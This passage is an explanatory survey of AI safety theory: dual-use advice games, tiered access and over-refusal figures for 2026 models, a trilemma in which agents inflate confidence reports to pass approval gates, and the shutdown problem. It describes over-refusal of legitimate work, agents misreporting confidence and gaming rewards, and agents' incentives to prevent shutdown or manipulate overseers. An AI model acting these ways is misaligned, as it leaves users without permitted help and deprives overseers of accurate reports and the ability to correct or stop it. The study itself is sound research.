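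Sahoo and colleagues also suggest training on a small core of shared values, such as about 30 based on human rights, instead of perhaps a million dimensions of cultural preference. This requires less data, but the model no longer represents values outside the core, and someone must decide what belongs in it. People who agree on the core may still disagree about what to do when two of its values, such as free expression and privacy, conflict. If developers settle those conflicts by combining people's rankings, Arrow's theorem applies again.

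## Public advice: helping defenders without helping attackers

Even when developers have decided which values a model should follow, they often cannot tell who is using it. Someone who suspects that a coworker is trying to upset them might ask a chatbot what to watch out for. A list of likely tactics would help them prepare, but it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to upset a coworker. Requests like this are dual-use, meaning the same answer can be used to protect people or to harm them.

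In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026), Mattsson, Berker and colleagues ask whether a sufficiently capable AI could get around the problem by finding advice that helps only people with good intentions. They prove that, in one class of conflicts, advice that both sides can read cannot fully help the defender without fully helping the attacker.

### The game and the theorem

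The model has a defender, an attacker and an AI that advises them. The defender and the attacker each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Both know the payoff for every pair of actions, but finding the best way to play may take more computation than they can manage, whereas the AI can always compute it.

Playing well usually involves chance, because a predictable player is easy to beat. Suppose the defender can guard one of three sites, worth 3 points, 1 point and half a point, and the attacker can attack one. If the attacker picks an unguarded site, the defender loses its value. Her best strategy is to guard the first site three quarters of the time, the second a quarter of the time and the third never. Her average loss is then at most three quarters of a point wherever he attacks, and no other strategy gives her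 as good a guarantee. The attacker's best strategy is likewise the one that guarantees him the largest average gain.

The theorem concerns three conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game of the class, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out his.
- No situational awareness: the AI cannot tell who is receiving its advice or in what role. Both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it, which excludes a coded message that only the defender can read.

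The three conditions cannot all hold if the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. Any two can hold together, depending on whether the AI publishes the defender's best strategy, tells it only to her, or says nothing. Unlike the other two conditions, a lack of situational awareness is not desirable in itself, but giving the AI that awareness reduces privacy and openness.

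### Why her best strategy reveals his

If the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy, the attacker can work it out too, because he has the same advice and at least as much computing power. He can then use her strategy to find his own best strategy.

In the example, he first calculates what each attack would earn against her strategy. Attacking the first site earns 3 points a quarter of the time, and attacking the second earns 1 point three quarters of the time, so each earns three quarters of a point on average. The third site earns only half a point, even though she never guards it, so he can rule it out. He must then attack the other two with probabilities that give her no reason to prefer guarding one over the other. Let x be the chance that he attacks the first site and y the chance that he attacks the second. If she guards the first site, she loses y on average, and if she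 guards the second, she loses 3x. So

3x = y and x + y = 1

He should therefore attack the first site a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time.

In a game with thousands of actions, the hard part is identifying which ones belong in the best strategies. The defender's strategy reveals these actions, leaving only linear equations to solve. To ensure that the equations have exactly one solution, Mattsson and colleagues consider only "generic" games, which have no coincidental ties between actions. Almost all games are generic, and adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs of any other game makes it generic with probability one.

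### What the attacker can compute

The AI's advice causes the conflict in the theorem only if the attacker cannot find his best strategy alone. Mattsson and colleagues assume that he can solve every problem in a class called DET, which includes these linear equations, but not every problem in P. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with their size, and finding a best strategy from scratch is among the hardest of them. Many processors working in parallel can solve DET problems very quickly. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that they cannot solve every problem in P this quickly. If DET and P turned out to be the same, the attacker could always find his best strategy without the AI. Maximal helpfulness and non-maximal harmfulness would still conflict, but the advice would not be the cause.

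This gap in computing power is narrow, because computers can often handle problems in P well, so an attacker with a good laptop might not need help with many of these games. Mattsson and colleagues therefore give a second version of the theorem, based on a harder problem. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker attacks one target with half her total strength. The stronger side there wins. A coin toss decides a tie at the first target, and the defender wins a tie at the second.

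With resources of strength 3, 5 and 8, the defender can split her strength evenly, but with 3, 5 and 6 she can't. If an even split exists, the attacker should attack the first target two thirds of the time, and otherwise half the time. Nobody knows a method that quickly determines, for every long list of strengths, whether an even split exists. But the defender's best strategy uses an even split whenever there is one, so anyone who reads that strategy learns whether one exists.

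Maximal helpfulness is a strict requirement because it must hold in every game. Requiring it in only some games would still leave the conflict in those games, because the attacker can use the same reasoning wherever the advice is enough for the defender.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem defines harm by what the attacker can work out, not by what the defender loses. Suppose that before any advice in the three-site game, the defender guards each site a third of the time and the attacker always attacks the first. She loses 2 points on average. After public advice, both play their best strategies and she loses only three quarters of a point. The advice is maximally harmful by the theorem's definition, yet she is much better off. If she had already been playing well and he had been wasting his attacks on the third site, the same advice would have raised her loss from half a point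 to three quarters. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff is hard to quantify in this model.

### Advice about hidden facts

The size is easier to measure when the players lack information instead of computing power. In the paper's second model, the AI knows a fact that matters to both players, who know only how likely each possibility is.

Suppose a treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, each gets half. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she gets 1/2 when the attacker happens to pick the same place, which is half the time, and 1 otherwise, so her average is 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they both go to the right place and get 1/2 each, so public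 advice does not improve her average in this game.

In other games, the AI can help the defender publicly by revealing only some of what it knows. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, the result depends only on whether the defender picks the right action, and in the other two, it depends only on whether the attacker does. Without advice, the defender wins half the time. If the AI always announces the situation, each player wins whenever their own choice matters, so the defender still wins half the time. But if the AI announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins all of those games and half of the rest, or 3/4 in total. When the AI is silent, the attacker knows that the result depends on him, but he doesn't know which action is right.

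Partial disclosure works here because some facts help only the defender, whereas the treasure game has a single fact that helps both sides equally. Deciding what to reveal can also be computationally hard. Mattsson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that finding the best public disclosure is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games.

### When the possibility of advice hurts the defender

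In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. In such a game, an AI meant to help the defender can leave her worse off, because the attacker changes his behaviour when he knows she has an adviser.

This can happen even if the advice is private. Suppose the defender faces one of two equally likely threats and may guess which it is or decline to guess. She loses 10 points for a wrong guess, so without an adviser she declines. The attacker gains from a mild move only if she declines, and from a harsh move only if she guesses correctly. He expects her to decline and makes the mild move, which leaves her with 3 points. Now suppose an AI tells her which threat is real. A correct guess earns her one point more than declining, whichever move he makes, so she always guesses. He expects this and switches to the harsh move, which leaves her with 2 points.

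Public advice can do much more damage. In another of the paper's games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. The table gives both players' payoffs for each choice the attacker can make.

| Attacker's choice | Her payoff if strong | Her payoff if weak | His payoff if she is strong | His payoff if she is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
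| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without an AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none, so he makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that can prove her strength will do so whenever she is strong, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. But when the AI is silent, he now infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. She then gets −10, and her average across the two cases falls from 2 to −3.5.

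In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI could bind itself in advance to reveal nothing. A promise alone is not enough, because the AI has a reason to break it once it knows the facts.

### How closely the games resemble real requests

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because they allow exact definitions of help and harm, and they do not claim that most real conflicts are zero-sum. Many requests involve no attacker, and an attacker may want money and not care how much the defender suffers.

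The model also assumes that both players act at once, but a company that learns of a flaw in its software first can repair it before anyone exploits it. Mattsson and colleagues note that an attacker might prefer information he can use quickly, even if it is incomplete, while a defender might want to prevent many kinds of attack. These differences in timing and needs give an AI more room to help one side than it has in the treasure game.

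Biology can be closer to the treasure game. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

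Computer security leaves more room for partial disclosure. People who maintain a program usually have its source code, the version that programmers write, while outsiders often have only the compiled version that a computer runs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 will help any user look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. This division is only approximate, because attackers can read open-source code too, and Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs.

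### Tiered access in 2026

The theorem no longer applies if the AI knows who is receiving its advice. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that the AI could ask follow-up questions that a real defender would find easy to answer, or draw on earlier conversations. Developers could also vet users in advance or encrypt the advice for a particular defender. Such checks are imperfect, because an attacker has a reason to pose as a defender whenever the advice is worth the trouble of pretending.

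Models can't reliably identify who is asking. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet people before giving them access to the strongest functions.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. A monitoring program reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything related to hacking to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If they block a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The safeguards intervened throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

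Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted security and life-science professionals. At first, only a set of American organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. In October, Anthropic widened access for security teams and created three tiers through the programme described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same division.

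OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. To join, people must verify their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

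OpenAI was more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the first OpenAI model able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The company planned a general release but initially reserved Astra's most advanced security functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. In November the company introduced a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

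### Refused requests

Safeguards that limit harmful advice also stop some legitimate work, a problem known as over-refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. It argued that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards of any kind intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate would have been much higher for biologists, since almost all their biology questions would have been blocked.

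Anthropic has since reported large reductions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November figures come from early testing.

| Date | Comparison | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5 before and after an update | Biology requests sent to a weaker model | About 85% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 | Security interventions per coding session | About 60% |
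| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 | Security blocks | About 60% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 | Biology blocks | About 40% |

The two security figures cover different products, but if they measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would block about 16% as often as Fable 5 did before the September change. Part of the September reduction came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws in source code, not from an improvement in telling good requests from bad ones. The figures also do not measure what share of legitimate requests the safeguards still block. Fable 5.1 sends requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, to a weaker model. After the August update, Fable 5 still did the same with requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology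 research.

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate requests if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 95 of those and 1% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 999 legitimate requests, which are about 91% of all the requests it blocks. A developer can make the filter less sensitive so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests, but it will then miss more attacks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, and Fable 5.1's safeguards still intervene more often than those of Opus 5.

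OpenAI has measured how much security work its models will do at each access tier. On an internal test of advanced security requests, such as getting past a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Approval for Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, therefore makes almost no difference to this kind of work. These figures don't measure over-refusal, because OpenAI intends such requests from the public to be refused. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to obtain forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no matching figure for legitimate requests, but warned that the safeguards might interrupt some, including long tasks with no obvious link to security.

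Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their argument is strongest where those models are good enough for the attack, because refusing to help the defender then does little to stop the attacker.

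### Openness and privacy

Tiered access also lets companies decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full security functions, so outsiders could not judge the selection. Access has since widened. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among the users of its security models or tools. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used by EU institutions, and the software's developers have published fixes for all four.

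Checking who people are requires information about them. Mattsson and colleagues ask whether an AI should be allowed to use someone's past questions, subscription or private data to judge their role. Using more of this information may help the AI distinguish defenders from attackers, but it reduces everyone's privacy, including that of the many people who pose no threat. OpenAI already applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and has extended its monitoring of them.

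Anthropic has announced a system that would let business customers use cloud infrastructure they control to store the data needed to detect misuse. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic would carry out any human review. This would protect confidential conversations from Anthropic, but leave the customer to investigate possible misuse by its own staff.

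## Agents that are helpful, calibrated and free to act without approval

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing code or sending payments. The people in charge often cannot judge how likely the agent's next action is to succeed. One solution is to have the agent, which may have better information, report its confidence before acting. An approval gate then lets it go ahead alone only if the reported confidence is high enough. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that an agent under such a gate cannot be fully helpful, calibrated and autonomous at once if some of its most useful actions are too likely to fail.

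### The three properties

They define the properties as follows:

- Helpful: on every task, the agent picks the most valuable action.
- Calibrated: the agent's report always equals the true probability that the action will succeed.
- Autonomous: the gate approves every action, so the agent never has to wait for a person.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a fault in a program by rewriting the faulty part, which has a 60% chance of working, or by adding a warning message for users, which has a 95% chance but is much less useful. The gate approves a change if the agent reports at least an 80% chance that it will work. The agent can have any two of helpfulness, calibration and freedom to act without approval by giving up the third.

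| Property given up | Action | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rewrite | 60% | The gate blocks the rewrite, and a person has to decide |
| Calibration | Rewrite | 80% | The agent goes ahead with a riskier change than it admits |
| Helpfulness | Warning message | 95% | The agent goes ahead, but the fault remains |

An agent that is both helpful and calibrated picks the rewrite and reports 60%, so the gate blocks the rewrite and the agent is not fully autonomous. If the best action falls below the threshold on a fifth of all tasks, such an agent can act without approval on at most four fifths of them.

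The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, two of which are unusual. Helpfulness depends on the action the agent picks, even if the gate then blocks it. Calibration must hold for each action separately, not just on average. Under the usual, averaged definition, the impossibility can disappear. Suppose half of an agent's best actions have a 60% chance of success and the other half are certain to succeed. If the agent reports 80% every time, its reports match its average success rate and the gate approves everything. But the gate can then no longer separate the risky actions from the safe ones, which was its purpose. Lovén and colleagues point out that ordinary calibration tests would not catch such an agent.

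### The Brier score and the agent's payoff

The less obvious part of the paper is about how an agent will behave if developers reward it for both calibration and acting. To reward calibration, they need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. One such rule is the Brier score, which is minus the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

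An agent with a 60% chance of success that reports 60% scores −0.16 if it succeeds and −0.36 if it fails, an average of −0.24. If it reports 80%, it scores −0.04 or −0.64, and the average falls to −0.28. In general, the average score for a report r and a true probability p is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, so the agent does best by reporting p, which makes the first term zero. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is always the single best strategy, as it is here.

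The gate adds a second reason to choose one report over another. In the model, the agent's payoff is

w_C·S(r, p) + w_A·q(r)·R

Here S(r, p) is the average calibration score, q(r) is the chance that the gate approves a report of r, and R is the task reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent gets if it is allowed to act. The weights w_C and w_A set how much calibration and acting count. For the Brier score, we can take S(r, p) to be −(r − p)², since the other term does not depend on r.

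In the rewrite example, p = 0.6, the threshold is 0.8 and the task reward is 1. An honest report of 0.6 incurs no calibration penalty, but the gate blocks the action, so the agent's net reward is 0. A report of 0.8 incurs a penalty of (0.8 − 0.6)²·w_C, or 0.04·w_C, and gains w_A. The agent therefore inflates its report whenever w_A is greater than 0.04·w_C, which means whenever calibration has less than 25 times the weight of acting.

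This comparison assumes that the agent has already chosen the rewrite. The payoff has no separate term for helpfulness, so the agent might prefer the warning message. If the warning earned a task reward of 0.3, the agent could honestly report 95% and receive 0.3·w_A. Inflating the report on the rewrite would then be better only if w_A exceeded about 0.057·w_C.

### How large the inflation is and how hard it is to detect

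With a sharp threshold, the agent reports either the truth or exactly the threshold. It inflates its report to the threshold if the truth is below it by less than the square root of w_A·R/w_C. For example, when w_A is 0.09·w_C and R is 1, the agent inflates its report if the truth is less than 30 points below the threshold.

If approval becomes gradually more likely as the report rises, the agent shifts its report until a further increase would cost as much in calibration as it gained in approval. For small w_A, the shift is about

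w_A·R·q′(p)/(2w_C)

where q′(p) is how steeply the chance of approval rises near p. If the chance rises by two percentage points for each extra point of confidence, and w_A is 0.05·w_C, an agent with a task reward of 1 adds about five points.

An overseer can detect inflation by comparing reports with actual success rates, but the number of observations needed scales with the inverse square of the inflation. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 actions are enough to detect an inflation of 20 points with a 5% chance of each kind of error, and about 600 are enough for 10 points. Inflation is easier to detect when the agent claims certainty, because a single failure proves the claim wrong. An agent that always reports 100% but succeeds 80% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 14 actions.

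An agent with a reason to inflate its reports won't necessarily learn to do so. With a sharp threshold of 80%, raising a report from 60% to 61% slightly lowers the agent's reward and still leaves the report below the threshold, so a learner that tries only small changes may stay honest. But some training methods vary the reports at random and reinforce those that get more reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that such training pushes an honest agent's average report upwards if, for instance, the variation follows a bell curve.

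### Why overseers prefer a sharp threshold

An overseer could try to reduce the incentive by making the chance of approval rise in a straight line with the agent's reported chance of success. But this rule is poor at separating good actions from bad ones. Suppose the overseer gains 2 points from a successful action, loses 3 from a failed one and gets nothing from a blocked one. The overseer then wants to approve every action with at least a 60% chance of success and no others. If the chance of approval equals the reported chance of success, an action with a 50% chance of success will go ahead at least half the time.

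A sharp threshold can do better if the overseer allows for inflation. Suppose w_A·R is 0.04·w_C, so that agents will inflate their reports by up to 20 percentage points. To approve actions whose true chance is at least 60%, the overseer sets the threshold at 80%. Agents whose true chance is between 60% and 80% report 80%, and those above 80% report honestly. For those below 60%, the penalty for inflating to 80% outweighs the gain from approval. The gate therefore approves exactly the right actions, even though many reports are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that no straight-line rule can do this, so the overseer's best rule gives agents a reason to inflate.

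*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), by two of the same researchers, extends the result to every strictly proper score. It also shows that the rule needs to be steep but doesn't have to jump at a single threshold. In the example, approval that rises steadily from 0% at a report of 70% to 100% at a report of 80% works equally well.

Inflation therefore need not lead to bad decisions, which makes the trilemma less alarming. But the overseer has to know the ratio of what the agent gains from acting to what it loses by inflating, and a single threshold works only if this ratio is the same for all actions. The method also fails if the agent gains too much from acting. For example, if w_A·R is 0.25·w_C, even a threshold of 100% lets through every action with at least a 50% chance of success.

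### The experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small, freely downloadable language model. They gave it 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 arithmetic, 30 factual and 30 programming. When they asked how confident it was, its answer was nearly always that it was certain, so they calculated confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer to each task.

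They sampled up to 32 answers per task and kept the one with the highest payoff, rather than training the model on the payoff. They calculated the payoff using the Brier score for the actual outcome and a bonus for reaching the threshold. They tried six sample sizes, six ratios of w_A to w_C, three thresholds and five random seeds, 540 configurations in total. For each, they measured accuracy, calibration, the share of answers that reached the threshold, and the inflation on hard tasks, those where the model's success rate was below the threshold.

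Without a bonus, selecting from 32 answers halved the average squared error of the confidence figures compared with taking a single answer. Setting w_A at four times w_C made that error 41% larger than without the bonus. On hard tasks with a 70% threshold, 65.8% of selected answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% of single answers. Random selection gave a share of 19.2%, so the increase came from selecting by payoff.

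The researchers repeated the whole experiment with two other model families, Gemma 2 and Yi, and all five predictions held for both. The table gives two of the effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measure | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks out of 100, at a threshold of 70% | 72 | 61 | 88 |
| Loss of calibration from the bonus (d) | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.06 |
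| Greater inflation on hard tasks than on others (d) | 5.35 | 6.37 | 3.84 |

Lovén and colleagues caution that the last row exaggerates the effect size because it treats each answer as a separate observation instead of averaging by task. A more basic problem is that d was even higher, at 6.47, when they picked Qwen's answers at random than when they selected them by payoff. They attribute this to the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks, so the contrast is not evidence that the bonus causes inflation.

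The other results are better evidence, but they show only that choosing answers by this payoff favours answers above the threshold. The model itself did not learn to misreport. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern would appear through training or in much larger models. They also revised two of their five statistical tests after specifying them, and published both versions.

### Earlier theorems on forecasts that drive decisions

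Economists and computer scientists already knew that a good scoring rule can stop working when a forecast influences a decision. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 for experts who predict the results of several possible actions. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The company will pay her for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

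If she is honest, the company picks wind, where she has nothing to add, and she earns nothing. If she falsely claims that wind is certain to lose money, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and her correction to the solar forecast earns an average of 2/9 under the rule in the example.

Chen and colleagues prove that a market with many such experts can reward honesty only if every action always has some chance of being chosen. The company must also divide each score by the probability of the action it took, so the score for an action chosen 1% of the time is multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if each might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more. The company must therefore sometimes choose an action it believes is worse, although it can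 make this as rare as it likes.

Random choice does not solve the trilemma, because the agent wants approval for its own sake, whereas the experts in Chen and colleagues' model care which action the company takes only because it affects their scores. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers experts who do have a stake in the decision, and proposes compensating them when it goes against their interests. The equivalent for the agent is to deduct w_A·R whenever the gate approves, so that it gains nothing by inflating its reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this makes the reports honest but does not improve the overseer's decisions if a suitable threshold is already available.

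The two models also differ in what the overseer can observe. In Chen and colleagues' model, the company sees only the result of the action it takes. Lovén and colleagues assume that the agent receives a calibration score on every task, even when the gate blocks the action. This assumption is realistic in training, where developers can check an answer without using it, but less so in deployment, where nobody may learn whether a blocked action would have worked.

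### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep an agent helpful and calibrated. Both give up some autonomy, so neither contradicts the theorem.

The first is commitment, where the overseer decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent has to report honestly and hand over any task whose best action is off the list or below the threshold. A person or a more capable system then carries out that action, so the work still gets done. That person or system must be good enough to do it, and the benefit shrinks if busy reviewers approve uncertain cases without checking them. Commitment also requires a way to enforce honesty, because the agent still gains from inflating its reports. Checking success rates afterwards may take hundreds of observations, as the detection result shows.

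The second way is to have one model choose the action and another, the critic, estimate its chance of success. Developers reward the critic only for calibration, so inflating the estimate does not increase its reward. In this version, nobody takes over the actions that the gate blocks, so their value is lost. If the gate blocks a fifth of all tasks, the loss could be up to a fifth of the largest possible reward.

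The critic must also have as much information about the action's chances as the agent does. A good average calibration score does not show that a critic is safe to rely on near the gate's threshold, because small errors hardly affect the score but can change which actions go ahead. For example, a critic that reports 82% for an action whose true chance is 77% loses only 0.0025 on the Brier score, but it lets the action through a gate set at 80%.

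### Whether developers reward agents this way

Most common training methods lack part of the payoff in the trilemma. Ordinary training from human feedback has no proper scoring rule. Models trained this way can still be overconfident because people often prefer answers that sound sure, but no calibration reward opposes that preference. Another common method rewards only correct answers. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), this encourages guessing, as did the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that the resulting models will be overconfident.

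Some newer methods do reward calibration, but without a gate. Damani and colleagues introduced one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)²

When a model is scored on a combination of correctness and Brier score, it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly, so the two aims do not conflict. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination.

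*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper but has no limit on its penalties. The model could then gain by being wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average under the logarithmic score, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. Under the Brier score, the honest answer would earn 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one 0.

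The nearest evidence from training comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studied reward functions where the reward for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence. In experiments on practical datasets, it found reward hacking, where a model raises its reward by misstating its confidence. As in the trilemma, the stated confidence affected the reward through more than the calibration score. The experiments had no approval gate, so the finding supports the general mechanism but not the specific predictions about thresholds.

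Lovén and colleagues argue that the field is moving towards the full payoff as agents report confidence and developers check those reports against results. Their opening examples, such as a coding agent that announces 92% confidence before changing a program, are illustrations, not documented cases of such training. But a developer could create the payoff unintentionally. If an agent trains behind a confidence gate and earns its task reward only by finishing the work, it benefits from approval even if nobody meant to reward autonomy. Adding a calibration score would complete the payoff. If the gate has a sharp threshold, one warning sign would be a cluster of confidence reports at or just above it.

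## Useful agents that accept being switched off

An approval gate controls an agent's actions one at a time, but people may also need to stop an agent altogether, for instance because it is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that can run programs and send messages may be able to interfere with a shutdown. Several theorems suggest that an agent with ordinary, sensible preferences will often have a reason to interfere, and that the qualities that make it useful can strengthen that reason.

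### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

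Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, concentrates on one part of this. He asks how to design an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button;
- does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent with the first two properties is shutdownable, and the third makes it useful. The game-playing program MuZero is shutdownable because it knows nothing about its off switch and cannot affect it. The difficulty arises with agents that know people can switch them off and can influence whether they do.

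Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points towards its goal if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance someone will press it. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by provoking people to press. The table shows the agent's average score for each choice, first with no bonus for shutting down and then with two possible bonuses.

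| Agent's choice | Chance of shutdown | No payment | Payment of 15 | Payment of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Cause | 90% | 1 | 14.5 | 10 |

The agent has no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown if it receives a reward of exactly 10 for being shut down. With no such reward, it does best by preventing shutdown, while a reward of 15 makes causing shutdown its best option.

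A method called utility indifference aims for that balance by giving the agent extra utility equal to what it would lose by shutting down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, report that this removes the incentive to influence the shutdown instruction. But an agent that loses nothing by shutting down also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid building other agents that ignore the instruction. Carey and Everitt found that no method proposed by then met all of Soares and colleagues' criteria.

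Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) point out in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that an agent like this is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. If the agent cannot turn itself off, it has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the switch, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues did.

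### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's first theorem connects what an agent prefers with what it does. In its setting, the agent can prevent, cause or leave alone the pressing of the button, and its choice changes only the chance of shutdown. An agent that prefers to keep running will then reliably choose to prevent shutdown, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably choose to cause it. The theorem has six conditions, in which a "prospect" is an outcome or a gamble over outcomes:

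- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on which others are available.
- Backward induction: it thinks at least one step ahead.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: if two histories differ only in whether it tried to influence the button, it considers them equally good.
- Indifference to shifts: moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
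- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Better chances: it prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

The proof follows the reasoning in the table. The agent looks ahead and treats each choice as a gamble between shutdown and continued operation. Interfering carries no penalty in this setting and the agent has no preference against it, so the agent's choice does not affect how good either outcome is. The agent therefore makes the better outcome as likely as possible.

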